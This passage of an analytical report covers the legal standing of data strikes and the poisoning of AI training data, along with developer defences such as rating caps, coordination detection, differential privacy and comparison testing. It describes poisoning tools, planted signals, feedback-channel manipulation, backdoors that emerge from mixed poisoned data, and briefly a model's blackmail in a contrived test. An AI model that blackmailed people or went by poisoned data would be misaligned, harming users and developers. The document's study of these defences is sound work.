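American labour law treats refusing to work differently from spoiling the work. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the National Labor Relations Act. Section 7 of the Act, reproduced in the NLRB's *Boeing complaint*, gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Employees don't need a union to have this right, according to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*. In 1962 the Supreme Court protected non-union workers who had walked out because their workplace was too cold. Labellers who are employees could stop work together over pay or distressing material. It is less certain that they could strike over a model's politics, because the NLRB's *Strikes, Pickets and Protest* describes the right as covering "work-related issues".

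The protection doesn't cover violence, destruction of property, sit-down strikes, or plans to stop, return and stop again. Sheppard Mullin's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal* adds partial strikes and slowdowns to the list, and the law review article *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices* describes how courts developed these limits. The Board reasons that people who stop for only part of the day avoid the "risk of replacement and loss of pay" that ordinary strikers accept. OnLabor's *Making Bad Law Worse* objects that the Board took a 1949 ruling on an unusual case, with 27 stoppages in five months, and extended it to many ordinary ones. Even if that criticism is right, it hardly helps labellers who mislabel on purpose, since they collect full pay for work they have spoiled.

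Losing this protection doesn't make a tactic a crime. In 1960 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board can't infer that a union is bargaining in bad faith solely from its use of economic pressure. A worker who joins a slowdown mainly risks dismissal.

Damaging an employer's property is riskier. In 2023 the Supreme Court considered a strike by drivers for Glacier Northwest, a concrete company, who walked out with wet concrete in their trucks. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Says Egregious Strike Misconduct Subject to Employer State Court* (2023) explains that the justices voted eight to one to let the company sue the union in state court. Strikers lose the Act's protection if they fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable and imminent damage caused by their sudden stoppage. Labellers who mix wrong labels into a finished dataset are at much greater legal risk than those who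 simply stop work, because an unfinished dataset doesn't spoil the way wet concrete does.

Many labellers can't rely on these rules because the Act doesn't cover independent contractors, and platforms such as Outlier use freelancers. Ordinary chatbot users aren't employees either, but they rarely need the Act's protection because nobody can dismiss them for withholding a review.

### Computer misuse

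The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). One provision punishes people who access a computer without permission and obtain information from it. This fits poisoning badly, since a poisoner supplies information and usually obtains none. Another provision punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The law defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant impaired the system intentionally, not just carelessly.

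*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018) introduced lawyers and policymakers to the problem of applying this law to attacks on machine learning. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues examined eight kinds of attack and concluded that poisoning a model through its feedback channel, as Tay's trolls did, probably violates the law's damage provision. A user who gives false ratings to make a chatbot worse closely fits their description. A user who gives honest ratings has been invited to do so by the developer and doesn't intend to impair anything.

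A union has already faced a CFAA claim over a campaign of mass calls and e-mails. In 2009 the Laborers' International Union accused a house builder, Pulte, of dismissing a man for wearing a union T-shirt. The union hired an automatic dialling service and urged its members to contact the company, and the volume of calls and e-mails kept Pulte's staff from doing their normal work. In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this could count as damage because it reduced Pulte's ability to use its systems. The judges found signs of intent in the union's call to "fight back", among other things. They rejected a separate claim of unauthorised access because Pulte let anyone ring or e-mail it. They also refused to order the union to stop, since Pulte had made little effort to negotiate before suing. The ruling let the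 damage claim proceed but didn't decide whether the union had broken the law.

The CFAA also bears on the "antidote" that Vincent and colleagues suggest poisoners could exchange for a concession. The act makes it a crime to threaten damage to a computer with intent to extort "money or other thing of value". Demanding cash would plainly be legally dangerous, and demanding a better privacy policy would be an unwise risk even though it might not count as extortion.

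British law is broader in one important way. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, either intending to impair a program or the reliability of data or being reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. It is also an offence to supply a program or data believing that others are likely to use it for this purpose, which could matter to anyone in Britain who distributes a poisoning tool.

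Nearly everything then depends on what "unauthorised" means. The leading example is the High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon, aged 16, had lost his job at an insurance firm and used a program to bombard it with e-mails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. He argued that a company with an e-mail server consents to receiving e-mail. The judges agreed up to a point, reasoning that a householder lets visitors walk up the path but doesn't consent to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". They suggested asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had requested permission. Parliament has since reworded the offence, but it still depends on consent.

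The judges' question works well for ratings. OpenAI would probably say yes to a user who asked to rate answers honestly along with some friends, and no to one who asked to submit ten thousand false ratings. The question works much less well for web pages. A company would surely refuse a cloaked picture if the artist asked, but the company sent its crawler to the artist's site, and the artist would often have refused that too.

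### Terms of service and the EU AI Act

Developers can also use their terms of service against poisoners. The Google terms that Siva Kumar and colleagues examined prohibited users from disrupting the service and from misrepresenting the source of material. American courts disagreed in 2020 about whether breaking such terms could count as hacking, and the Supreme Court narrowed the law the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Kilovaty (2024) explains in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that the test is now whether a technological gate blocked the user's access. Kilovaty thinks that prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions bypass such a gate, but pressing a thumbs-down button does not.

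A company can still close a user's account or sue for breach of contract, though only if the person accepted its terms. That would include most chatbot users and paid labellers, but not an artist who posts on her own website. A breach is also weak evidence that someone behaved badly, because the company writes the terms. For example, a company could ban users from discussing how they rate its answers, and a group that ignored the ban would have done nothing dishonest.

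The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with developers. In the article that Stuff republished, Tanner and colleagues note that the Act requires appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. This duty, set out in Article 15, applies to high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must protect these systems from poisoned data whether it comes from a criminal or a protester, but this duty does not by itself make the protester's actions illegal.

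Scripted campaigns by real people may escape the Act's transparency rules. Kunst and colleagues point out that Article 50 requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it, so a campaign whose organisers check each message may have nothing to disclose. Kunst and colleagues propose making a platform register as a political committee if it writes or selects the posts, directs when and to whom they go, and takes money from a political actor. That would cover a party's app but perhaps not one that the dam's builder paid for, since a construction company isn't obviously a political actor.

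### Questions for the courts

No court is known to have ruled on a protest that poisoned an AI model. A prosecutor's first difficulty would be that a website owner waits for a company's crawler to request a page, whereas Lennon and the Laborers' Union sent messages to their targets. The prosecutor could reply that Poison Fountain's supporters deliberately answer those requests with harmful material. The British Act helps the prosecutor a little, because it covers people who cause an act as well as those who do it themselves. The defence would be stronger if the crawler had ignored a request to stay out.

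Courts would also have to decide when a model is damaged. A model that produces gibberish plainly is, but the answer is less clear if a campaign made a model give displaced families more weight and left its other abilities intact. The judges in the Pulte case consulted a dictionary, which defined integrity partly as an "original perfect state". A model in training has no such state, and its developer changes it every few months. Treating an unwanted value as damage would also give developers a legal right to keep their preferred values in the model. A court might hesitate to grant that right when the ratings were honest.

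For labellers, a court might have to decide whether a training set counts as property that strikers must protect, and whether a freelancer under constant screen monitoring is an employee. Close control by a company usually makes a worker more likely to count as an employee, so the surveillance that Outlier's workers complain about might help them claim the right to strike.

Intent would be hard to prove in most of these cases, but probably not in Poison Fountain's, because its operators have announced that they want to damage AI systems. Campaigners who are honest about their aims are easier for the public to judge and for prosecutors to convict.

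## What developers can do

A developer can act without waiting for a court, because it decides what its models train on and can restore an old version if training goes wrong. But most defences rely on patterns in the data, and a trade union's ratings can form the same pattern as a fraudster's. The defences a developer chooses therefore also determine which groups can influence the model.

### Checking sources and content

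The easiest thing for developers to check is where a document came from. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where opponents of AI discuss their tools, since people there had named three of the sites that fed generated pages into Common Crawl. But a blocklist built from Reddit would have missed the two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which supplied 88.5 per cent of the generated material the team found in Common Crawl.

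Tarpits are easier to contain. Zhang's team ran a crawler on an ordinary website and on a local copy of the tarpit Iocaine with pages of similar size. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On the Iocaine site, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests. A limit on pages per site would cap the waste, but the crawler would miss parts of very large legitimate sites.

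Removing duplicates works against tools that reuse their pages. Common Crawl had saved 179 pages from one blogger's tarpit, but only 55 of them were distinct. Removing duplicates does almost nothing against tools that write new material for each visitor. Of 525 saved pages from Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes maze, only 16 were duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues also advise developers to check facts, test what programs do and verify the outside tools that code relies on. Their results suggest that simply checking whether those tools exist would fail. About 3 per cent of the imports in Poison Fountain's code pointed to something the team couldn't find, compared with 10 per cent in The Stack, a public collection of real code. Running the code would catch more of the broken logic, but programs from the web seldom come with tests that define what they should do.

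Developers also can't simply hand the human reviewers' job to another model. The team gave six language models the same instructions as its human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with the reviewers at 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.92.

Even a much better filter would miss some harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data, so checking each batch separately can miss the danger.

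Filtering can also fail when nobody has tampered with the data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviors that Google's Gemini models pick up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples didn't remove these behaviors, but having a different model write new answers to the same prompts did. If that holds for poisoned data too, a developer who finds bad examples should replace them with good ones. This takes more work than deletion, and somebody has to decide what a good answer is.

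### Limiting accounts and finding coordination

A developer can limit how much each account's ratings count. If 10,000 users rate one answer each and one enthusiast rates 1,000, the enthusiast supplies 9 per cent of the ratings. If the developer counts at most ten ratings from each account, that share falls to 0.1 per cent.

Hillel and colleagues found that 100 planted ratings among 10,000 changed some of their small model's answers, which gives developers a reason to set the limit low. They call for robust auditing of user feedback and more caution with unfiltered ratings. Their simulated user put a false claim into the prompt and then approved the answer that repeated it, so one useful audit could set aside ratings of answers that mostly repeat what the user wrote.

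A limit on ratings per account restricts careful daily raters much as it does spammers, and it doesn't stop someone who opens many accounts. To apply the limit, the developer also has to know which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic removes that information before it uses feedback, but it could count each account's ratings first.

To catch people with many accounts, a developer can look for accounts that were opened at about the same time, rate the same answers within minutes of each other or share a payment card. This search has two serious weaknesses. It can miss cyborg propaganda, which comes from real people with real accounts that show few signs of being fake. It can also flag people who behave alike without coordinating. If a newspaper reports on a local dam, a thousand residents may ask a chatbot about it that evening and dislike the same answer without having spoken to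 each other.

Zhang's team found that supporters and opponents of AI on Reddit used reports, votes and bans against each other. In one forum, a member asked for a bot that would ban anyone who belonged to the opposing communities. The team recommends that platforms watch for calls to vote together and review bans based on community membership. A developer that discards ratings from suspected campaigns would similarly need to review those decisions, or people could get their opponents' ratings discarded by making those opponents look coordinated.

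### Differential privacy

Some defences work without identifying who is coordinating. Companies use differential privacy, for example, to stop a model from revealing personal data. It limits how much any single record can change the result of training, including records that people supply to change the model deliberately.

Take two datasets, *d* and *d*′, that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training process, which includes some randomness. Training is differentially private if, for any set *S* of possible resulting models,

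Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A small *ε* means strong privacy. If *ε* is 1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, *δ*. If *ε* is 15, the factor is over three million, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection.

The usual way to achieve this changes each step of training. The software computes how each example in a batch would move the model's weights on its own. It shortens any movement longer than a fixed limit, *C*, adds the movements together, and then adds random noise in proportion to *C*.

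Limiting how far each example can move the model can hurt a group that wants it to learn something unusual, because unusual lessons tend to need large movements. Suppose the group supplies ten of the 100 examples in a batch, and each of its examples pulls with a strength of 5, while each of the others pulls with a strength of 1. The group then supplies 50 of the 140 units of pull, or 36 per cent. Capping each example's pull at 1 cuts the group's share to 10 per cent. The noise then blurs the direction of the remaining pull.

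Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied what this does to collectives. They built on Hardt's result about a group that can respond to the model after every training step, and measured success by how close the weights come to the ones the group wants. Their guarantee says that the remaining distance is, with high probability, at most

(1 − *ηB*)^*T* · *D* + (*σC*/*b*) · Γ · Δ

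*D* is the starting distance, *T* the number of steps, *η* the size of each step, *σ* the amount of noise and *b* the smallest batch. *B* is proportional to the group's share of the data. Δ is larger for models with more weights, and Γ describes how the noise builds up.

The first part shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the second part, which comes from the noise added for privacy, remains. After long training Γ approaches 1/*B*, so the second part is roughly proportional to the noise divided by the group's share. If a developer doubles the noise and changes nothing else, a group therefore needs twice the share for the same guarantee.

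The team then tested the simpler tactic of planting a signal on four kinds of data. In the résumés, members inserted the same small dash as in Hardt's experiment. In pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, they altered a corner patch or added a faint grid and changed the labels. In a bank's marketing records, they shifted one number. The researchers trained models without privacy protection and with six values of *ε* from 15 down to 1, repeated each test three times, and looked for the smallest group that succeeded almost every time. With all four kinds of data, the group had to be larger when privacy was stronger.

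### What differential privacy costs

Stronger privacy can also make the model less accurate. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Solanki's models at an intermediate value of *C*.

| | No differential privacy | *ε* = 15 | *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 86 | 61 | 44 |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| Skills in résumés | 96 | 86 | 86 |
| Bank marketing | 82 | 82 | 80 |

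Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't use privacy to stop a collective without making its own model uncompetitive. This is convincing for the pictures of objects, where accuracy nearly halved, but much less so for the digits and the bank records. On an easy task, a company could make organising harder with little loss of accuracy. The table also doesn't show how much a chatbot's performance would fall, because the models tested were small classifiers.

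The trade-off is hard to escape because differential privacy protects records regardless of who supplied them. It treats a thousand residents with one account each the same as one contractor with a thousand accounts. The formal limit also loosens quickly for groups, since *k* people with one record each get a combined limit of *kε*. With an *ε* of 1, ten people could make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely. The method therefore gives a firm guarantee against one person with one record, but its guarantee against a large group, honest or not, is too weak to be useful, though the noise still hinders both.

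Some groups might accept less influence over an AI model in exchange for stronger privacy. In a simple economic model, Solanki's team gives a collective two costs. The cost of recruiting enough members rises as privacy gets stronger, in proportion to 1/*ε*, while the risk of exposing them rises as privacy gets weaker, in proportion to e^*ε* − 1. The total is lowest at an intermediate level of privacy, but the team chose the constants arbitrarily, so the model can't identify that level. Still, labellers who fear dismissal could reasonably prefer a system that hides them to one that amplifies their influence, and people may join more readily if they believe they will be hidden.

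Companies could also use privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any company has done this, but they cite research on how employers can invoke privacy law to keep workplace data from workers' representatives.

Developers usually add the noise during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining on public data. The noise would then reduce the influence of people who rate answers, whom the developer invited to take part, but not the influence of anyone who poisons web pages. A developer worried mainly about covert poisoning needs nearly the opposite.

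### Testing what new ratings change

A developer can measure how a batch of ratings changes a model without knowing who is behind the ratings. The developer trains two copies of the model, one with the new ratings and one without, keeping everything else the same, and asks both a wide range of questions. If ratings about a dam have also changed the model's answers about mines and motorways, they have changed its values, and the developer can decide whether to keep that change.

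Earlier cases suggest that this is worth the effort. Ordinary tests missed both GPT-4o's flattery and the manipulation of Baumgärtner's reward models. The comparison between the public's constitution and Anthropic's used a similar design to the one proposed here and found differences in social bias.

Comparing two copies of a model this way requires a second training run and a great many questions. By a standard statistical formula, a developer needs about 400 answers from each copy to reliably detect that a model takes one side ten percentage points more often than before, and nearly 10,000 to detect a shift of two points. Developers also find only the problems they test for, and a backdoor stays hidden unless somebody happens to use its trigger. Anthropic acknowledges in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that evaluations like Petri, its tool for auditing a model's behaviour,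 are only proxies for misconduct in real use.

A developer can reduce the need for such tests by using ratings to judge quality and setting the model's values separately. Users' clicks would help the developer judge whether an answer was clear and complete, while a public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec would set out how the model should treat contested questions. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a chatbot team that went part of the way by treating clicks as one score among several.

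Complaints about quality are hard to separate from disagreement in practice, because a thumbs-down on an answer about immigration may mean that it was badly written or that the user disagreed with it. Asking people for a reason would help a little. Separating the two also takes away an influence that ordinary users have now, however slight. This is fair only if users get some other say over the document, such as a survey whose results the developer has to address.

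### What companies do with chats and ratings now

The main chatbot companies let people keep ordinary chats out of training, but each makes exceptions. The table combines the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic with the terms of Google's Gemini. The Gemini terms come from Google's privacy notice, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

| | Ordinary personal chats | Rated chats |
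|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the user allows it, or if its systems flag them for safety review | May train on them, and keeps the whole conversation for up to five years |
| Google | Trains on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | May train on what users send as feedback, even with the setting off |

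What users can withhold in a data strike depends on each developer's data controls. OpenAI's training opt-out covers only new conversations, though its Temporary Chat mode also keeps a conversation out of training. Codex, its coding tool, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on a user's full working environment. Anthropic promises in *Updates to our consumer terms* not to use deleted conversations in future training, so Claude users could strike by coordinating to delete their chats. As of May 2026, Google told users that its activity settings don't control whether it turns their chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

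Businesses get stronger protection, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the owner of a company account can also switch off the rating buttons for everyone in it. Switching them off protects trade secrets, but it also takes away employees' easiest way to influence the model.

Of the three companies' help pages cited here, only Google's mention differential privacy. *About personalization with Connected Apps* says Google takes steps to reduce personal information in certain chats, or applies techniques such as differential privacy, before training on them. How much differential privacy would weaken a group's influence on the model depends on the privacy parameter *ε*.

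### Opt-outs and disclosure

If a company respects refusals, people can no longer justify poisoning its data on the grounds that it takes their work against their wishes, which is one of the better excuses for doing so. Demand for refusal is high. Zhang and colleagues report that over a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. They also cite research finding that over 28 per cent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a public training set, became fully closed to crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

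When sites block crawlers, developers lose data, and the loss skews what remains. After independent broadcasters closed their sites to crawlers, government-controlled outlets made up a larger share of the state media still available. A developer could recover the missing data by paying the broadcasters for a licence, which many of them presumably want.

The exception for ratings is the weakest part of the current opt-outs. OpenAI and Anthropic could ask for permission to use the conversation when a user submits a rating, and still count the rating if the user says no.

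Users also need to know how their ratings affect a model. OpenAI and Anthropic say in their help articles that feedback may be used to train models, but they don't explain there how much a rating counts or how they combine it with others. People can vote strategically if they know the exact rule, but a company could keep much of the benefit of disclosure by publishing less exact information after it has used the ratings. This could include how many ratings it used, whether it capped each account's influence, and how the model's answers changed. Outsiders could then check for another failure like GPT-4o's, and campaign organizers would learn whether they had achieved anything.

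### Negotiating and answering

A developer can recognise a union of labellers or an artists' association and agree in writing on what its members will supply and on what terms. Meta's pauses and exemptions show that a company will sometimes change how it collects data under organised pressure, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the protests. But both companies could later withdraw these concessions. A contract would bind both sides and give the developer data of known origin.

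Developers already have some of the tools they need to negotiate with groups that supply data. OpenAI lets organisations that use its API share feedback and their own evaluations for future training, and they can stop sharing at any time. A disability charity could in principle supply tests of how a model treats blind users, then withdraw them if OpenAI ignored the results. But OpenAI set this up to help customers improve its models for their needs, and it doesn't promise contributors any say in the outcome. The larger problem with negotiation is that an association represents only its members, while changes to a model affect everyone who uses it. A developer can let artists decide what happens to their own pictures, but it shouldn't let them alone decide how the model discusses copyright.

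For questions that affect everyone, a developer could publicly invite people to propose changes to the model's values, with reasons, and commit to responding. By a fixed date, it would publish each distinct argument, its decision and an explanation. OpenAI's 2025 survey came close, since the company disclosed some of the proposals it refused and why, but it chose the questions itself. On its Gemini privacy pages, Google explains how people can ask it to correct inaccurate data in the chatbot's answers. This narrower channel may help someone whom Gemini has confused with a criminal, but it isn't meant for disputes about values.

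Software could send such a channel a million submissions overnight. The developer can manage this by answering each argument once, however many copies arrive, and by using representative surveys to find out how many people agree. Answering would still take staff time and cause some embarrassment, since the developer would have to defend unpopular decisions in public. A duty to answer doesn't oblige the developer to change anything. The duty would mainly help small groups with good arguments, which gain least from counting votes.

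### Matching the response to the action

A data strike calls for no technical defence, because nobody has supplied anything harmful. The developer should leave the strikers' data out of its next model and negotiate if it needs the data back. It may look for substitute data, as an employer may hire replacement workers, but it shouldn't use a workaround, such as the exception for ratings, to get the strikers' data.

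Developers can treat cloaked art in nearly the same way. A developer that finds a cloaked picture should discard it rather than clean it with a tool like LightShed, because a cloak is about as clear a refusal as an artist can attach to a picture. The developer loses a tiny part of its training set, the model doesn't learn to imitate the artist's style, and users don't get output damaged by the cloak.

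When people openly organise to submit sincere ratings, they are giving the developer feedback it asked for. The developer should count these ratings under the same limits as everyone else's, test how they change the model, and answer the organisers publicly. If the organisers want to change the model's values, that question should go to a process that also includes people who disagree. Adding new caps or extra noise because a campaign is succeeding would be hard to defend.

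Covert poisoning justifies the full set of technical measures. The developer should block the source, replace the bad examples, retrain if necessary and warn other developers who may have collected the same pages. The developer has nobody to bargain with, and paying for an "antidote" would encourage more poisoning.

Developers will often be unsure which of these they are facing. If a developer finds a thousand similar ratings of answers about the dam, all from new accounts, it could keep the ratings out of training, publish a short notice of what it found and give whoever is responsible a month to explain. The notice would warn a covert group that it needs to hide its coordination better. But the residents could come forward and show the instructions they followed and the accounts they used, and the developer could then include their ratings. A contractor working for the dam's builder would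 have to explain who paid for the ratings.
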